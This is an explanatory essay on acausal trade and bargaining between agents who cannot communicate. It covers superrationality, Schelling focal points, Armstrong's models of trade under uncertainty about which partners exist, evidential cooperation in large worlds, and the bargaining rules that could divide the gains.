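# Acausal bargaining: how agents that only model each other divide the gains

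## Trade without contact, and the problem of agreeing on terms

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who have no contact with each other, so they cannot make offers, deliver payments or punish cheating. Each does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do likewise, or because it takes its own choice as evidence that the other will. The idea comes from an old argument in game theory about whether two people who reason alike should cooperate when they cannot talk. *Acausal Trade* (2025), a reference page on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to agents who have different goals and no direct evidence of each other's existence.

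Even if such agents are right to cooperate, they still have to agree on terms. Many different exchanges would leave both of them better off, some favoring one agent and some the other. Ordinary traders would settle on one by haggling, but neither of these agents has any way to make a proposal.

### Playing against a copy

The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who reason identically. In this game, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent plays against her psychological twin, who is in a separate room. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and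 the cooperator gets nothing.

An agent who follows causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, will defect because nothing she does changes the twin's choice. Defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. She gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and $1,000 instead of nothing if the twin defects. The twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000.

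Douglas Hofstadter, in a 1983 column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), thought this reasoning left out a fact that the players know. Two children who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if reason alone determines what to do in the dilemma, both players will make the same choice, which rules out the two outcomes in which they choose differently. That leaves a choice between a million dollars each and a thousand dollars each. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they reason this way, count on the others to do the same, count on the others to count on it, and so on.

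He also tried the game on twenty friends. Each chose once, C to cooperate or D to defect, and that choice counted against all nineteen others. Each pairing paid $3 apiece for mutual cooperation, $1 apiece for mutual defection and $5 to a lone defector. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Even the cooperators mostly disappointed him, since one had flipped a coin and another did not want to go on record as a defector. The result is weak evidence against the argument, which concerns ideal reasoners, but it is a reason not to assume that an actual partner reasons ideally.

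Under evidential decision theory, an agent can have reason to cooperate even if the other player is not an exact copy of her. She treats her own choice as evidence about the other player's and picks the act with the highest expected payoff given that evidence. With the million-dollar payoffs, she should cooperate if the chance that their choices match is above 50.05 per cent; with Hofstadter's payoffs, it must be above five in seven. Under functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, she chooses the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. She therefore cooperates with her twin without treating every statistical correlation as a reason to act.

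Philosophers have not settled this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that both sides still have committed supporters, even though the discussion has become more technical. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal theorist's answer for an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. But two embezzlers are much less alike than two copies, and a would-be acausal trader has to estimate how much likeness is enough.

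### From copies to strangers

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, compares an agent whose copy is in the next room with one whose copy is in the next universe. The first pair will interact after they have decided, but the second pair never will. Armstrong calls the second case "fully" acausal trade. He separated the two because a simple method he had devised for breaking up acausal deals works between universes but not between rooms. In the full case, the agents cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or an outside enforcer.

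The partners need not want the same things either. In Armstrong's example of an ideal trade, one agent likes staples, another likes green objects, and each is confined to its own place. Both make green staples. Each gives up almost nothing by adding the feature the other likes, and gets more of what it likes in a place it will never see. This requires agents to care about things they can never encounter. Some people find that odd, but according to a reply on LessWrong, people do this all the time, for instance when they are upset by the suffering of strangers long dead.

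Unlike a copy, a stranger isn't guaranteed to reason as the agent does, so the agent needs another basis for inferring that the favor will be returned. One agent might know how the other's mind works, simulate it, or work out that an agent with such goals probably exists and would see the advantage in trading. (Armstrong's fuller model, which has many rooms whose occupants may not exist, quantifies that probability.) A partner who predicts well enough will foresee an agent backing out at the last moment, and will do nothing for that agent. The arrangement fails if either side predicts poorly.

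Similarity can also help agents with different values cooperate. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies distant agents who want different things but make decisions in similar ways, so that one agent's choice to compromise is evidence that the others compromise too. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Treutlein sees no principled line between ECL and trade by mutual simulation, since in both cases each agent tries to work out what the other concludes while the other does the same.

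### Two good deals and no way to choose

Green staples are an easy case because making them requires little sacrifice from either agent, so there is nothing to haggle over. Suppose instead that staples and green objects must be made from the same limited material, and that two deals are possible, one that puts more of the material into staples and one that puts more into green objects. Each agent does its part only if it predicts that the other is following the same terms, and preparing for a deal uses up one unit of value. Without any trade, each agent gets 2. The table uses invented numbers and lists the staple-lover's payoff first.

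| | Green-lover aims at the green deal | Green-lover aims at the staple deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Staple-lover aims at the staple deal** | 1, 1 | 6, 3 |
| **Staple-lover aims at the green deal** | 3, 6 | 1, 1 |

Both agents do better under either deal than with no trade, so the argument for cooperation supports both deals and gives no reason to pick one over the other. The staple-lover should aim for whichever deal it expects the green-lover to aim for. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, describe a bare version of this game as a coordination problem that standard best-response reasoning cannot solve.

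Superrationality does not solve the agents' problem, because their positions mirror each other. If each aims at the deal that favors itself, they fail to match and get 1 apiece. The same happens if each aims at the deal that favors the other. The best they can do with an identical rule of this kind is to each toss a private coin, which produces a match half the time and an average of 2.75 each. That is less than the 3 that either would get by accepting its worse deal. Hofstadter described a similar problem in a puzzle where one of twenty people can win a billion dollars by asking for it, but only if nobody else asks. His superrational players each ask with probability one in twenty, and more often than not nobody gets the money.

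Treutlein proves a similar result formally, using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a "dependency equilibrium". This is a joint belief about what all the players do, under which each player's action has the best expected payoff conditional on taking it. Under such a belief, one agent's choice can be evidence about another's, as superrational reasoning requires. Treutlein shows that any outcome better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium without such dependence can be a dependency equilibrium. Agents can therefore cooperate on a very wide range of terms, including some that give one side nearly all the gain.

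A decision theory can explain why the agents should cooperate without determining the terms. The numbers in the table come from each agent's *utility function*, a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome. In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* is what the agents get if there is no deal, here 2 each. An outcome is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if no agent can do better without another doing worse. The staple deal and the green deal are both efficient. No trade is inefficient because either deal would make both agents better off. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that takes the achievable outcomes and the disagreement point and returns exactly one outcome. A rule that treated these two agents evenly would return 4.5 each, the average result of choosing between the deals by a single coin toss, which both agents would have to see.

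The staple-lover's utilities would describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by ten, so the 6 and the 3 do not show that the staple-lover gains more from the staple deal than the green-lover does. Anyone who wants to divide the gains "equally" must first specify the units.

Most real problems have a continuum of possible deals instead of two. Treutlein adapts an example from Armstrong in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend on either one's goals. Alice's utility is the number of units spent on her. Bob has diminishing returns on what each person spends on him, so *y* units from either person yield √(2*y*), and his utility is the sum of the two yields. If both spend only on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. This is inefficient because Bob's last units add little to his utility, whereas the first units from Alice would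 add a lot. At an efficient deal both spend the same amount *y* on Bob, which gives Alice 15 − 2*y* and Bob 2√(2*y*). Both gain for any *y* between 1.25 and 2.5. Alice does best near the lower end, where her utility approaches 12.5 and Bob gains almost nothing. Bob's utility approaches 4.47 near the upper end, where Alice gains almost nothing. Every deal in this range is efficient, so they need another criterion to choose one.

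### Obvious answers

People sometimes solve such problems without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked an unscientific sample of respondents to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City, with no agreed place or time and no way to get in touch. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon works only because each person expects the other to think of it, and to expect the same in return. An option that people settle on in this way is called a Schelling point, or focal point.

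The method also worked when interests conflicted. Schelling told pairs of people that they could share $100 if each wrote down a claim and the two claims added up to no more than $100. Thirty-six out of forty people claimed $50. In another game, almost the same as the one in the staple and green table, two players got $3 and $2 if both named "heads", $2 and $3 if both named "tails", and nothing if they differed. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 players who would gain more from it and 15 of the 22 who would gain less. Random pairs drawn from those answers would match about 58 per cent of the time, modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. Players did much better when they could follow a stronger convention, alphabetical order. Three players, labeled A, B and C, had to write the letters in the same order, with the largest prize for the player whose letter came first.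 Most wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 players labeled C, even though that order gave them the smallest prize.

Small details can change which split people choose. When two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax, most divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, most went back to an even split.

Later experiments suggest that focal points help less when players' interests conflict. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford and colleagues gave players two options, one of them labeled X. Isoni and colleagues report that 76 per cent chose X when every successful match paid both players $5, so two random players would match 64 per cent of the time. When a match paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, with each option favoring a different player, the expected rate fell to 38 per cent, below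 the 50 per cent expected if players chose at random.

Schelling's respondents also had a great deal in common. He noted that prominence depends on "time and place and who the people are", and the people he asked about meeting in New York were probably from around New Haven. In Aaron Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), he said that many were Yale students. New England's colleges mostly separated men and women at the time, so couples met in New York, where the trains came into Grand Central. Later students almost never chose Grand Central when he asked them the same question. Present-day cultures differ too. The experiments in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (2014) had over a thousand online participants, mostly from India and the United States, who could coordinate on an even division or on one of two lopsided divisions with a slightly larger total. Participants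 in India played for the lopsided divisions significantly more often than those in the United States, and a Santa Fe Institute notice (2014) reports that players in the two countries had different expectations of each other.

Agents in separate universes may share no city, calendar or customs. Treutlein hopes that a bargaining solution could still stand out to them if it rests on axioms that any of them might find plausible. Andrew Critch looks to shared norms that separate civilizations could each reach by reasoning. Even the most abstract of Schelling's answers, "$50", needs more common ground than it appears to, because his respondents could both write it only once the prize had been put in dollars. The staple-lover and the green-lover have no common currency in which to find a midpoint.

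## Trading with a distribution of possible agents

The agents have no common unit for comparing their gains, so Armstrong, in a series of posts from 2017, assumes one. He treats each agent's utility function as a fixed scale and calls a deal fair if both sides gain the same amount, each measured on its own scale. He doesn't defend this split, but he uses it to study how much trade there will be when no agent knows which others exist.

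Armstrong's model has *N* rooms. The agent in room *i* exists with probability *p*ᵢ and wants to maximize a utility *u*ᵢ. It can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of its utility to raise another agent's. The agents may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong keeps *N* finite because it is unclear how to rank outcomes spread over infinitely many disconnected places.

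An agent in this position has only a statistical estimate of its trading partners. It can work out how often life arises, perhaps run some simulations, and assign probabilities to various kinds of agent, but it can't learn about any particular one. It also can't announce itself, so if the others think room 7 is probably empty, the agent in room 7 can't correct them.

### The double decrease

Suppose there are two rooms, and each unit of help is harder to give than the last. An agent that has raised the other's utility by *x* gives up its own utility at a rate of *x* per further unit, so it gives up *x*²/2 in total to provide *x*. Under the equal split, the other agent matches each unit given. If both agents certainly exist, each gives until providing another unit would take as much utility as the 1 it gets back, which happens at *x* = 1. Each gives up 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of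 1/2.

Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability *q*. Giving a unit brings back only *q* units on average, so each agent stops when the marginal cost reaches *q*, having given *q* units at a total cost of *q*²/2. The other agent exists and gives *q* in return with probability *q*, so each expects to receive *q*² and to gain *q*²/2 after costs. At *q* = 1/2 the expected gain is 1/8, a quarter of the gain when the other agent is certain to exist.

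Armstrong calls this the double decrease. A partner who is half as likely to exist also gives half as much, because it has the same doubts, so each agent expects to receive only a quarter as much. Cutting back is still the right response, because if both agents kept giving 1 at *q* = 1/2, each would lose 1/2 by giving, receive an expected 1/2, and gain nothing overall.

Other doubts work the same way. An agent may be unsure what its partner wants, whether the partner will do its part, or whether the two can agree on terms. Each doubt lowers both the chance of a return and the amount worth offering.

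Armstrong extends the idea to a trade network, the set of possible agents who each act for the others' benefit in the expectation that the others do the same. In a reply to readers, he considers the case where every agent is certain to exist. If helping one agent does nothing for the rest, an agent with *n* partners gains *n*/2, and losing a partner reduces that gain only by the partner's share. The loss is more than proportional when one action, such as making green staples, can serve several goals at once, because a smaller network has fewer such combinations.

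Uncertainty about who exists reduces the gains from trade much more. On the same assumptions, an agent with 100 possible partners, each 10 per cent likely to exist, gives 0.1 to each of them. It loses 0.5 in total by doing so and expects to receive 1, so it gains 0.5, the same as it would gain from a single certain partner. With ten certain partners it would gain 5, even though the expected number of partners is the same. Armstrong thinks the number of possible agents could be so absurdly large that a lot of trade happens anyway.

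### Insurance against never existing

The agents would not cut back if they had agreed before any of them knew whether it would exist. Armstrong pictures this agreement as a negotiation between "waiting souls", disembodied representatives of each utility function who meet before the universe begins. If they weighted all utilities equally, a goal would keep its full weight even as the chance of anyone holding it fell toward zero. So he has them weight each utility by the probability that its agent exists, and maximize *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂. The agent in room 1 then raises *u*₂ until each further unit would require giving up *p*₂/*p*₁ units of *u*₁, and the agent in room 2 raises *u*₁ until each further unit would require giving up *p*₁/*p*₂ units of *u*₂. When the two probabilities are equal, both ratios are 1, however small the probabilities are, so each agent gives 1 and there is no double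 decrease.

This can be a bad deal for an agent that finds itself existing. Suppose the agents exist independently, each with probability *q*. An existing agent gives up 1/2 for certain and receives 1 with probability *q*, so it expects *q* − 1/2, which is a loss whenever *q* is below 1/2. Its representative had a better reason to sign, because the deal also benefits the agent's goal when the agent does not exist. If room 1 is empty, an agent in room 2 will still raise *u*₁ by 1. Averaged over the cases where its agent exists and where it doesn't, each representative expects to gain *q*/2, which is positive whenever *q* is above 0.

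Armstrong argues on LessWrong that it is always too late to take out this insurance. He compares it to the counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays a large prize, but only to an agent that would have paid on tails. An agent that considers the game in advance profits from committing to pay. An agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails has nothing to gain by paying. Agents can prepare for most problems of this kind, but they can't insure against not existing, because an agent that can prepare for anything already exists.

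The argument concerns profit, and Armstrong grants that there might be a more abstract reason to honor the deal. An agent that already decides as if it did not know it existed would honor it, but Armstrong argues that an agent without that disposition never has an incentive to acquire it. He also sees practical problems with the deal, since the parties would need a common prior over possible agents and a way to exclude logically impossible ones.

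Armstrong allows exceptions. If someone had simulated the agents beforehand and the simulations could negotiate, agreeing would benefit the simulations, and perhaps also an agent that couldn't tell whether it was one. Joining could also benefit an agent if a large network of agents already kept to such a deal and enforced it. And if every possible world is real, as modal realists believe, an agent might care what happens in the worlds where it never existed. It would then have a reason to deal with the agents there, but Armstrong counts that as ordinary acausal trade, because those agents exist.

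### Turning down a losing deal

In a companion post on LessWrong, Armstrong restricts the bargain to agents that actually exist, so a utility counts only in worlds that contain its agent. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 exist, and *p*₁₂ the probability that both do. Agent 1 knows that it exists, so it assigns probability *p*₁₂/*p*₁ to agent 2 existing and raises *u*₂ until the marginal cost reaches that value. Agent 2 likewise raises *u*₁ until the marginal cost reaches *p*₁₂/*p*₂. If the agents' probabilities of existing are equal and independent, both limits equal *q*, and the double decrease occurs again. If the two agents can't both exist, neither raises the other's utility.

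Even on these terms, one side can lose. Suppose agent 1 exists with probability 0.2 and agent 2 with probability 0.8, independently. Agent 1 is fairly sure that agent 2 exists, so it gives 0.8 and loses 0.32 utility by doing so. Agent 2 doubts that agent 1 exists, so it gives only 0.2 and loses 0.02. Each expects to receive 0.16, so agent 1 has an expected loss of 0.16 and agent 2 has an expected gain of 0.14. Armstrong also considers weighting each agent's utility by its probability of existing, which would further favor the agent more likely to exist.

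Agents that follow his "advantage only" rule would refuse. They treat no trade as the disagreement point and join only if they expect to gain. The rule makes the double decrease worse, since agents that would have joined a joint plan at a loss now drop out, and their partners no longer receive what those agents would have given. In the example, though, the agents could both gain by trading on other terms. If each gave 0.2, agent 1 would expect to gain 0.14 and agent 2 would expect to gain 0.02. Many other pairs of amounts would also benefit both, and the advantage-only rule doesn't specify which pair to use.

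### Who finds partners

The rare agent does badly in this example because its partner believes such agents are rare. An agent trades well when the agents best placed to help it also expect it to exist. Common goals therefore do well, because many agents hold them and can return a favor. Simple goals also do well, because strangers can guess them even if they start from different priors and have each updated on their own existence.

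How easily an agent can be helped from a distance also depends on the form of its goal. An agent that wants as many staples as possible is easy to help because it benefits from every extra staple anywhere. An agent that cares about the average quality of staples is nearly impossible to help, because additional staples can bring the average down. Goals with diminishing returns fall in between. For example, an agent that values the number of unique flourishing humans gains less from new ones as duplicates become more likely. Armstrong also describes an agent that wants to maximize the number of nodes in a network in which every node knows every other node's name. This goal is easy to state but useless for acausal trade, because someone in another universe could build a second network, but its nodes could never learn the names in the first.

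Trade also requires compatible goals. An agent that wants more green objects and one that wants fewer may have little to offer each other except restraint, and such conflicts make extortion possible. Designers could also build agents that refuse acausal trade, which would leave other agents with fewer trading partners.

Unusual agents gain little from trade, but they also have less reason to take part. Armstrong imagines a population of humans who all want the same thing and put one person in charge of all their resources. By coincidence, that person's way of deciding has no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents have based their behavior on what humans are generally like, so this person can keep everything without changing how those agents behave. The population can't exploit this deliberately, because distant agents could predict the plan. A rare agent might take its own existence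 as evidence that its kind is more common than it had thought, but only others of its kind can make the same inference.

### Trade in a large universe

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) replaces Armstrong's uncertain rooms with a universe so large that almost every kind of agent probably exists somewhere. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality". ECL relies only on the correlation between agents' choices. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), an FAQ by supporters, distinguishes this from acausal trade in the usual sense, in which an agent helps a particular partner on condition that the partner helps in return.

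An agent need not return the favor to the agent whose choice it influences. In the FAQ's example, Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. The FAQ suggests that Alice should help Charlie. If everyone helps the agent whose choice influences their own, Bob helps Alice, and Alice's decision to follow this rule is evidence that Bob does too.

In Treutlein's model of ECL, a large number of players live in separate universes. Each has a type, which fixes its values and its circumstances, and *p*(*t′*|*t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any other given player being of type *t′*. With enough players, what a player does in its own universe makes up a negligible part of its expected utility. What matters is what players of each type do everywhere else. A compromise benefits type *t* if

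Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) · *G*(*t′*) ≥ *p*(*t*|*t*) · *L*

where the sum runs over all types other than *t*. *G*(*t′*) is the extra utility that a player of type *t′* produces for type *t* by compromising instead of pursuing only its own values, and *L* is the utility that a player of type *t* stops producing for its own type. The loss carries the weight *p*(*t*|*t*) because a player who compromises must expect others of its type to do the same. If there are two types and a player thinks 90 per cent of the others share its type, each helper of the other type must provide at least nine times what each player of its own type gives up.

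Treutlein uses this model to test Armstrong's double decrease. Two types have equal resources, and each can spend its own on either type's goals. The table, calculated from Treutlein's formulas, gives each type's gain from trade as a percentage of what it would get without trade. The logarithmic case assumes a billion units of resources.

| Probability that another player is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
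|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, gains fall roughly with the square of the probability once it is small, as Armstrong's model predicts. With logarithmic returns they fall much more slowly, and nearly in proportion to the probability when resources are vast, because the first few units spent on a neglected goal are worth so much that spending them makes sense even for a partner who is probably rare. Treutlein takes this case from Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which getting any deal at all matters far more to the parties than getting a larger share of it. Both the double decrease and the loss from accepting a poor split therefore depend on how quickly returns diminish.

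In this model, a type's rarity reduces the gains from trade less if everyone agrees about how rare it is. In one of Treutlein's examples, with square-root returns, both types know that three quarters of the players are of one type and a quarter are of the other. Under the bargaining rule Treutlein uses, trade raises the common type's expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to about 0.39. The gains are much smaller when each type expects most other players to be like itself.

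### Correlation with agents who want other things

Players may also doubt whether the others decide similarly enough for their choices to be linked. Treutlein shows that, with many players, they can include this doubt in the same probabilities. The doubt does no harm if it applies equally to every type. But a player might be confident that those who share its values decide as it does, and skeptical about everyone else.

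In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni thinks this is plausibly the real situation. On DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, so ECL may give humans and early AI systems no reason to change what they do. Suppose the two types are equally common, and a player's choice is linked to the choices of everyone who shares its values but only one in nine of the others. By Treutlein's formulas, the gains are then the same as if only 10 per cent of players were of the other type. They fall from 41 per cent to 0.6 per cent with square-root returns, and from 93 per cent to 9 per cent with logarithmic ones.

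Jim Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, gives a reason to expect such a pattern. (Buhler wrote the essay in 2023 and posted it with a warning that it might not reflect the author's current views.) When two animals look and behave alike, the cause is usually common ancestry rather than convergent evolution. Buhler thinks linked decisions likewise probably come from shared genes, experiences or design, which also shape what an agent values. Somebody who has just eaten lunch is more likely to decide in step with her pre-lunch self than with a stranger in another universe who happens to accept the same decision theory, though a change of mood might break even the link with her earlier self. The agents linked to her will therefore mostly share her values, and the values of the rest will be hard to predict.

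The supporters' FAQ responds to the worry that correlations with strangers are weak. It argues that if the chance of influencing any one agent is small but roughly independent across a vast number of agents, the total influence is still large. That is a good reply to someone who thinks ECL would achieve too little to bother with, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's objection, which concerns the balance between agents who share the player's values and agents who don't. A larger universe contains more of both, and those who share the player's values would give something up along with the player. The FAQ dismisses influence on exact copies as irrelevant to the choice because they have the same values, but in Treutlein's condition they count against compromising, since each copy that compromises produces less of what the player wants.

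The FAQ's more promising suggestion is that agents could be linked through a very general choice. Even if their concrete options have nothing in common, they might all face the choice of whether to commit to the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. A commenter on the FAQ doubts that this works, because when an agent has to make an actual sacrifice, its choice may be evidence only about others facing a similar sacrifice, and no longer about everyone who once considered the general commitment.

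In 2024, Martín Soto raised the further difficulty that there may be no correct figure for such a correlation. Alice's belief that Bob would cooperate if she did is a prediction about how his reasoning would turn out, and nothing tests it if she doesn't cooperate. Two agents could agree on every mathematical fact they can check and still disagree about such untested cases. In Soto's example, Alice decides against making a commitment because she predicts that Bob would respond badly. Bob would in fact have responded well, and had expected her to make it. They miss a deal that both wanted, and because her prediction is never tested, she has no reason to predict differently next time.

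Soto is mildly optimistic that very capable reasoners would converge on similar methods, and estimates a chance of about 20 per cent that distant superintelligences that wanted only to coordinate would fail because their methods differed. Treutlein assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, and warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely. Treutlein's model also leaves out uncertainty about which bargaining solution the other players will choose.

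## Choosing a split when no offer can be made

Nobody makes an offer in ECL, but Treutlein treats it as a bargaining problem, partly because every agent has to choose a compromise. An agent that helps the others has to decide how much, and any amount favors some of them over others. Treutlein also hopes that a rule with plausible axioms will be a Schelling point, but presents this as a guess about psychology and does not derive it from game theory.

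### Two rules for dividing the gains

John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. If two agents would get *d*₁ and *d*₂ without a deal, the rule picks the payoffs *x*₁ and *x*₂ that maximize the product of their gains,

(*x*₁ − *d*₁)(*x*₂ − *d*₂)

among the deals that leave neither worse off. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- The deal is efficient.
- Rescaling an agent's utility function, or adding a constant to it, does not change the deal.
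- Swapping the agents' names swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else.
- Removing deals that the rule did not choose does not change its choice.

The second axiom removes the need for a common unit. Multiplying one agent's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal still has the largest product.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. Each agent gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for, and that fraction is as large as possible. The rule violates the fourth axiom but satisfies another, under which an agent never ends up with less when new deals raise only that agent's best possible gain.

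Treutlein thinks Nash's rule is the more likely Schelling point, because the axioms for extending Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule to more than two agents look contrived, and that rule ignores how many agents share a goal. Suppose three agents can divide one extra unit of utility, and two of them want exactly the same thing. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives half the unit to the shared goal, whereas Nash's gives it two thirds, as if each agent had received a third. Treutlein also reports that Google Scholar searches find more than ten times as many papers on Nash's rule, but acknowledges that Nash's fame and head start may explain this. The count is also weak evidence about what agents in other universes find obvious, since it only covers papers by human economists.

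### What each rule gives Alice and Bob

In the efficient deals, Alice and Bob each spend the same amount *y* on Bob's goal, which gives Alice 15 − 2*y* and Bob 2√(2*y*). The table shows the split under each of several rules.

| Rule | Alice | Bob | Does rescaling Bob's utility change the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 | 3.16 | |
| Nash | 11.31 | 3.84 | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 11.30 | 3.85 | No |
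| Equal gains | 10.89 | 4.05 | Yes |
| Largest sum of utilities | 14 | 2 | Yes |
| Largest sum after equalizing variances | 8.75 | 5 | No |

The first two rules give almost the same deal here, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky result depends on how each agent's maximum gain is defined. The figures above use the best deal the other agent would still accept, which is 12.5 for Alice and 4.47 for Bob. Treutlein's definition uses the best possible outcome, even if the other agent gives up everything. That raises the maximums to 15 and 7.63 and changes the deal to 10.96 for Alice and 4.02 for Bob. Two agents who both use the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but define the maximums differently, could therefore disagree more than one who uses it and one who uses Nash's rule.

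The equal-gains split, which Armstrong calls fair, depends on how each agent's utilities are scaled. If Bob's utilities were all multiplied by ten, it would give Alice 12.15 and Bob only 3.38 on his old scale. Maximizing the sum of utilities is even more sensitive to scale. On the original scale it leaves Bob worse off than with no trade, and on the new one both agents would spend everything on Bob and Alice would get nothing.

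Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that all cooperators should maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that give everyone the same gains. Treutlein agrees that the weights must match, and proves that agents who use different weights can leave gains unclaimed. Any efficient deal maximizes some weighted sum. In this example, a weight of 1.92 on Bob's utility reproduces Nash's deal, and any weight between about 1.58 and 2.24 benefits both agents.

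The dispute is about how to choose the weights. Oesterheld suggested scaling the utility functions so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes. This makes the original units irrelevant, but it doesn't account for what the agents would get without a deal. If every way of allocating Alice's and Bob's resources counts as equally likely, the weight on Bob's utility is 2.5. Alice then gets 8.75, less than the 10 she could get by ignoring Bob.

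Treutlein makes the same objection with a simpler game. One agent can give up 1 unit of utility so that the other gains 3, and the other has nothing to offer in return. Their utility functions have equal variance, so maximizing the normalized sum requires the first agent to make the sacrifice. An agent that expects to lose from a compromise has no reason to join it, so Treutlein prefers rules that start from the disagreement point.

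### When the agents use different rules

Suppose Alice acts on the deal that is best for her, *y* = 1.25, and Bob acts on the one that is best for him, *y* = 2.5. Alice spends 1.25 units on Bob, and Bob spends 2.5 on himself and 2.5 on Alice. She gets 11.25 and he gets 3.82. Both still gain, and Bob is only about 0.06 short of the most he could have while Alice gets 11.25. The mismatch does so little harm because each agent's help is useful whatever the other does.

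A mismatch can do more damage when agents can shift utility between them at a constant rate. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of two agents can either take 2 units of utility for itself while the other loses 1, or give both agents 0.5. If both choose the same option, each ends up with 1, which is what Nash's rule recommends. If they choose differently, the one that took 2 ends up with 2.5 and the other with −0.5. Treutlein doubts that such exact ties are common, and thinks the even split would stand out if they were.

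Trade collapses if each agent helps only those whose rule it finds fair. If Alice insists on *y* = 1.25 and Bob insists on *y* = 2.5, they don't trade and are left with 10 and 3.16. Armstrong expects large trade networks to include agents with unusual ideas of fairness, and thinks the agents with the broadest ideas of fairness will join the largest networks. These agents will probably also make less profit from each partner, because partners who know that an agent will accept anything better than no trade have a reason to leave it barely better off.

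In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a way to be flexible without rewarding greed. Two agents who can read each other's source code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 8 each if they always defect and 12 each if they always cooperate, which the first agent considers fair. Suppose the second agent will cooperate in only three rounds and wants the first to cooperate in all four, which would give the first agent 9 and the second 14. The first should refuse, because otherwise every agent that could predict its acceptance would offer it nothing better.

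The second agent might instead sincerely believe that 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself is fair. Accepting that split would reward agents for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. But the first agent, if it is Yudkowsky's, could accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second, which gives both more than 8. The second agent would have got 12 by agreeing to the even split, so it gains nothing from its view of fairness. It can accept this outcome for the same reason, since the first agent gets less than the 11 that the second considers fair.

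Armstrong replied that each agent could receive the share the other considers fair for it, here 11 and 12, which is better for both. A commenter objected that the second agent would then get 12 no matter how small a share it assigned to the first, so it would lose nothing by being spiteful. Under Yudkowsky's version, it would get at least a little less for each step its idea of fairness moved away from the other's.

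Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure. Each agent specifies the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and the procedure picks the best of those that all the agents accept. In one example, two agents get 1 each if both always cooperate and nothing if both always defect, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every unit by which an agent falls short of 1.1, it lowers its 0.8 limit on the other's payoff by 0.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, most of the possible gain, even though their demands are incompatible. Sometimes several outcomes tie and the procedure picks one arbitrarily, so agents with no contact would still need a way to make the same choice.

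Random rejection can deter greedy offers just as a smaller payoff can. A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes agents that reject unfair offers at random, often enough that greedier offers have a lower expected return. In Yudkowsky's game, an agent could accept the offer of 9 for itself and 14 for the other with a probability below two thirds, and otherwise always defect, so that the other agent would expect less than 12.

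### Threats and the disagreement point

The figures of 10 for Alice and 3.16 for Bob assume that without a deal each would pursue only its own goal. In ordinary bargaining, the parties can see what happens when talks break down, but acausal traders hold no talks. Treutlein considers two candidates for the disagreement point: this selfish default and the threat point, which Nash introduced in 1953. To get a better deal, each agent in Nash's approach chooses what it would do if there were no deal, so it has a reason to choose something that would hurt the other more than itself.

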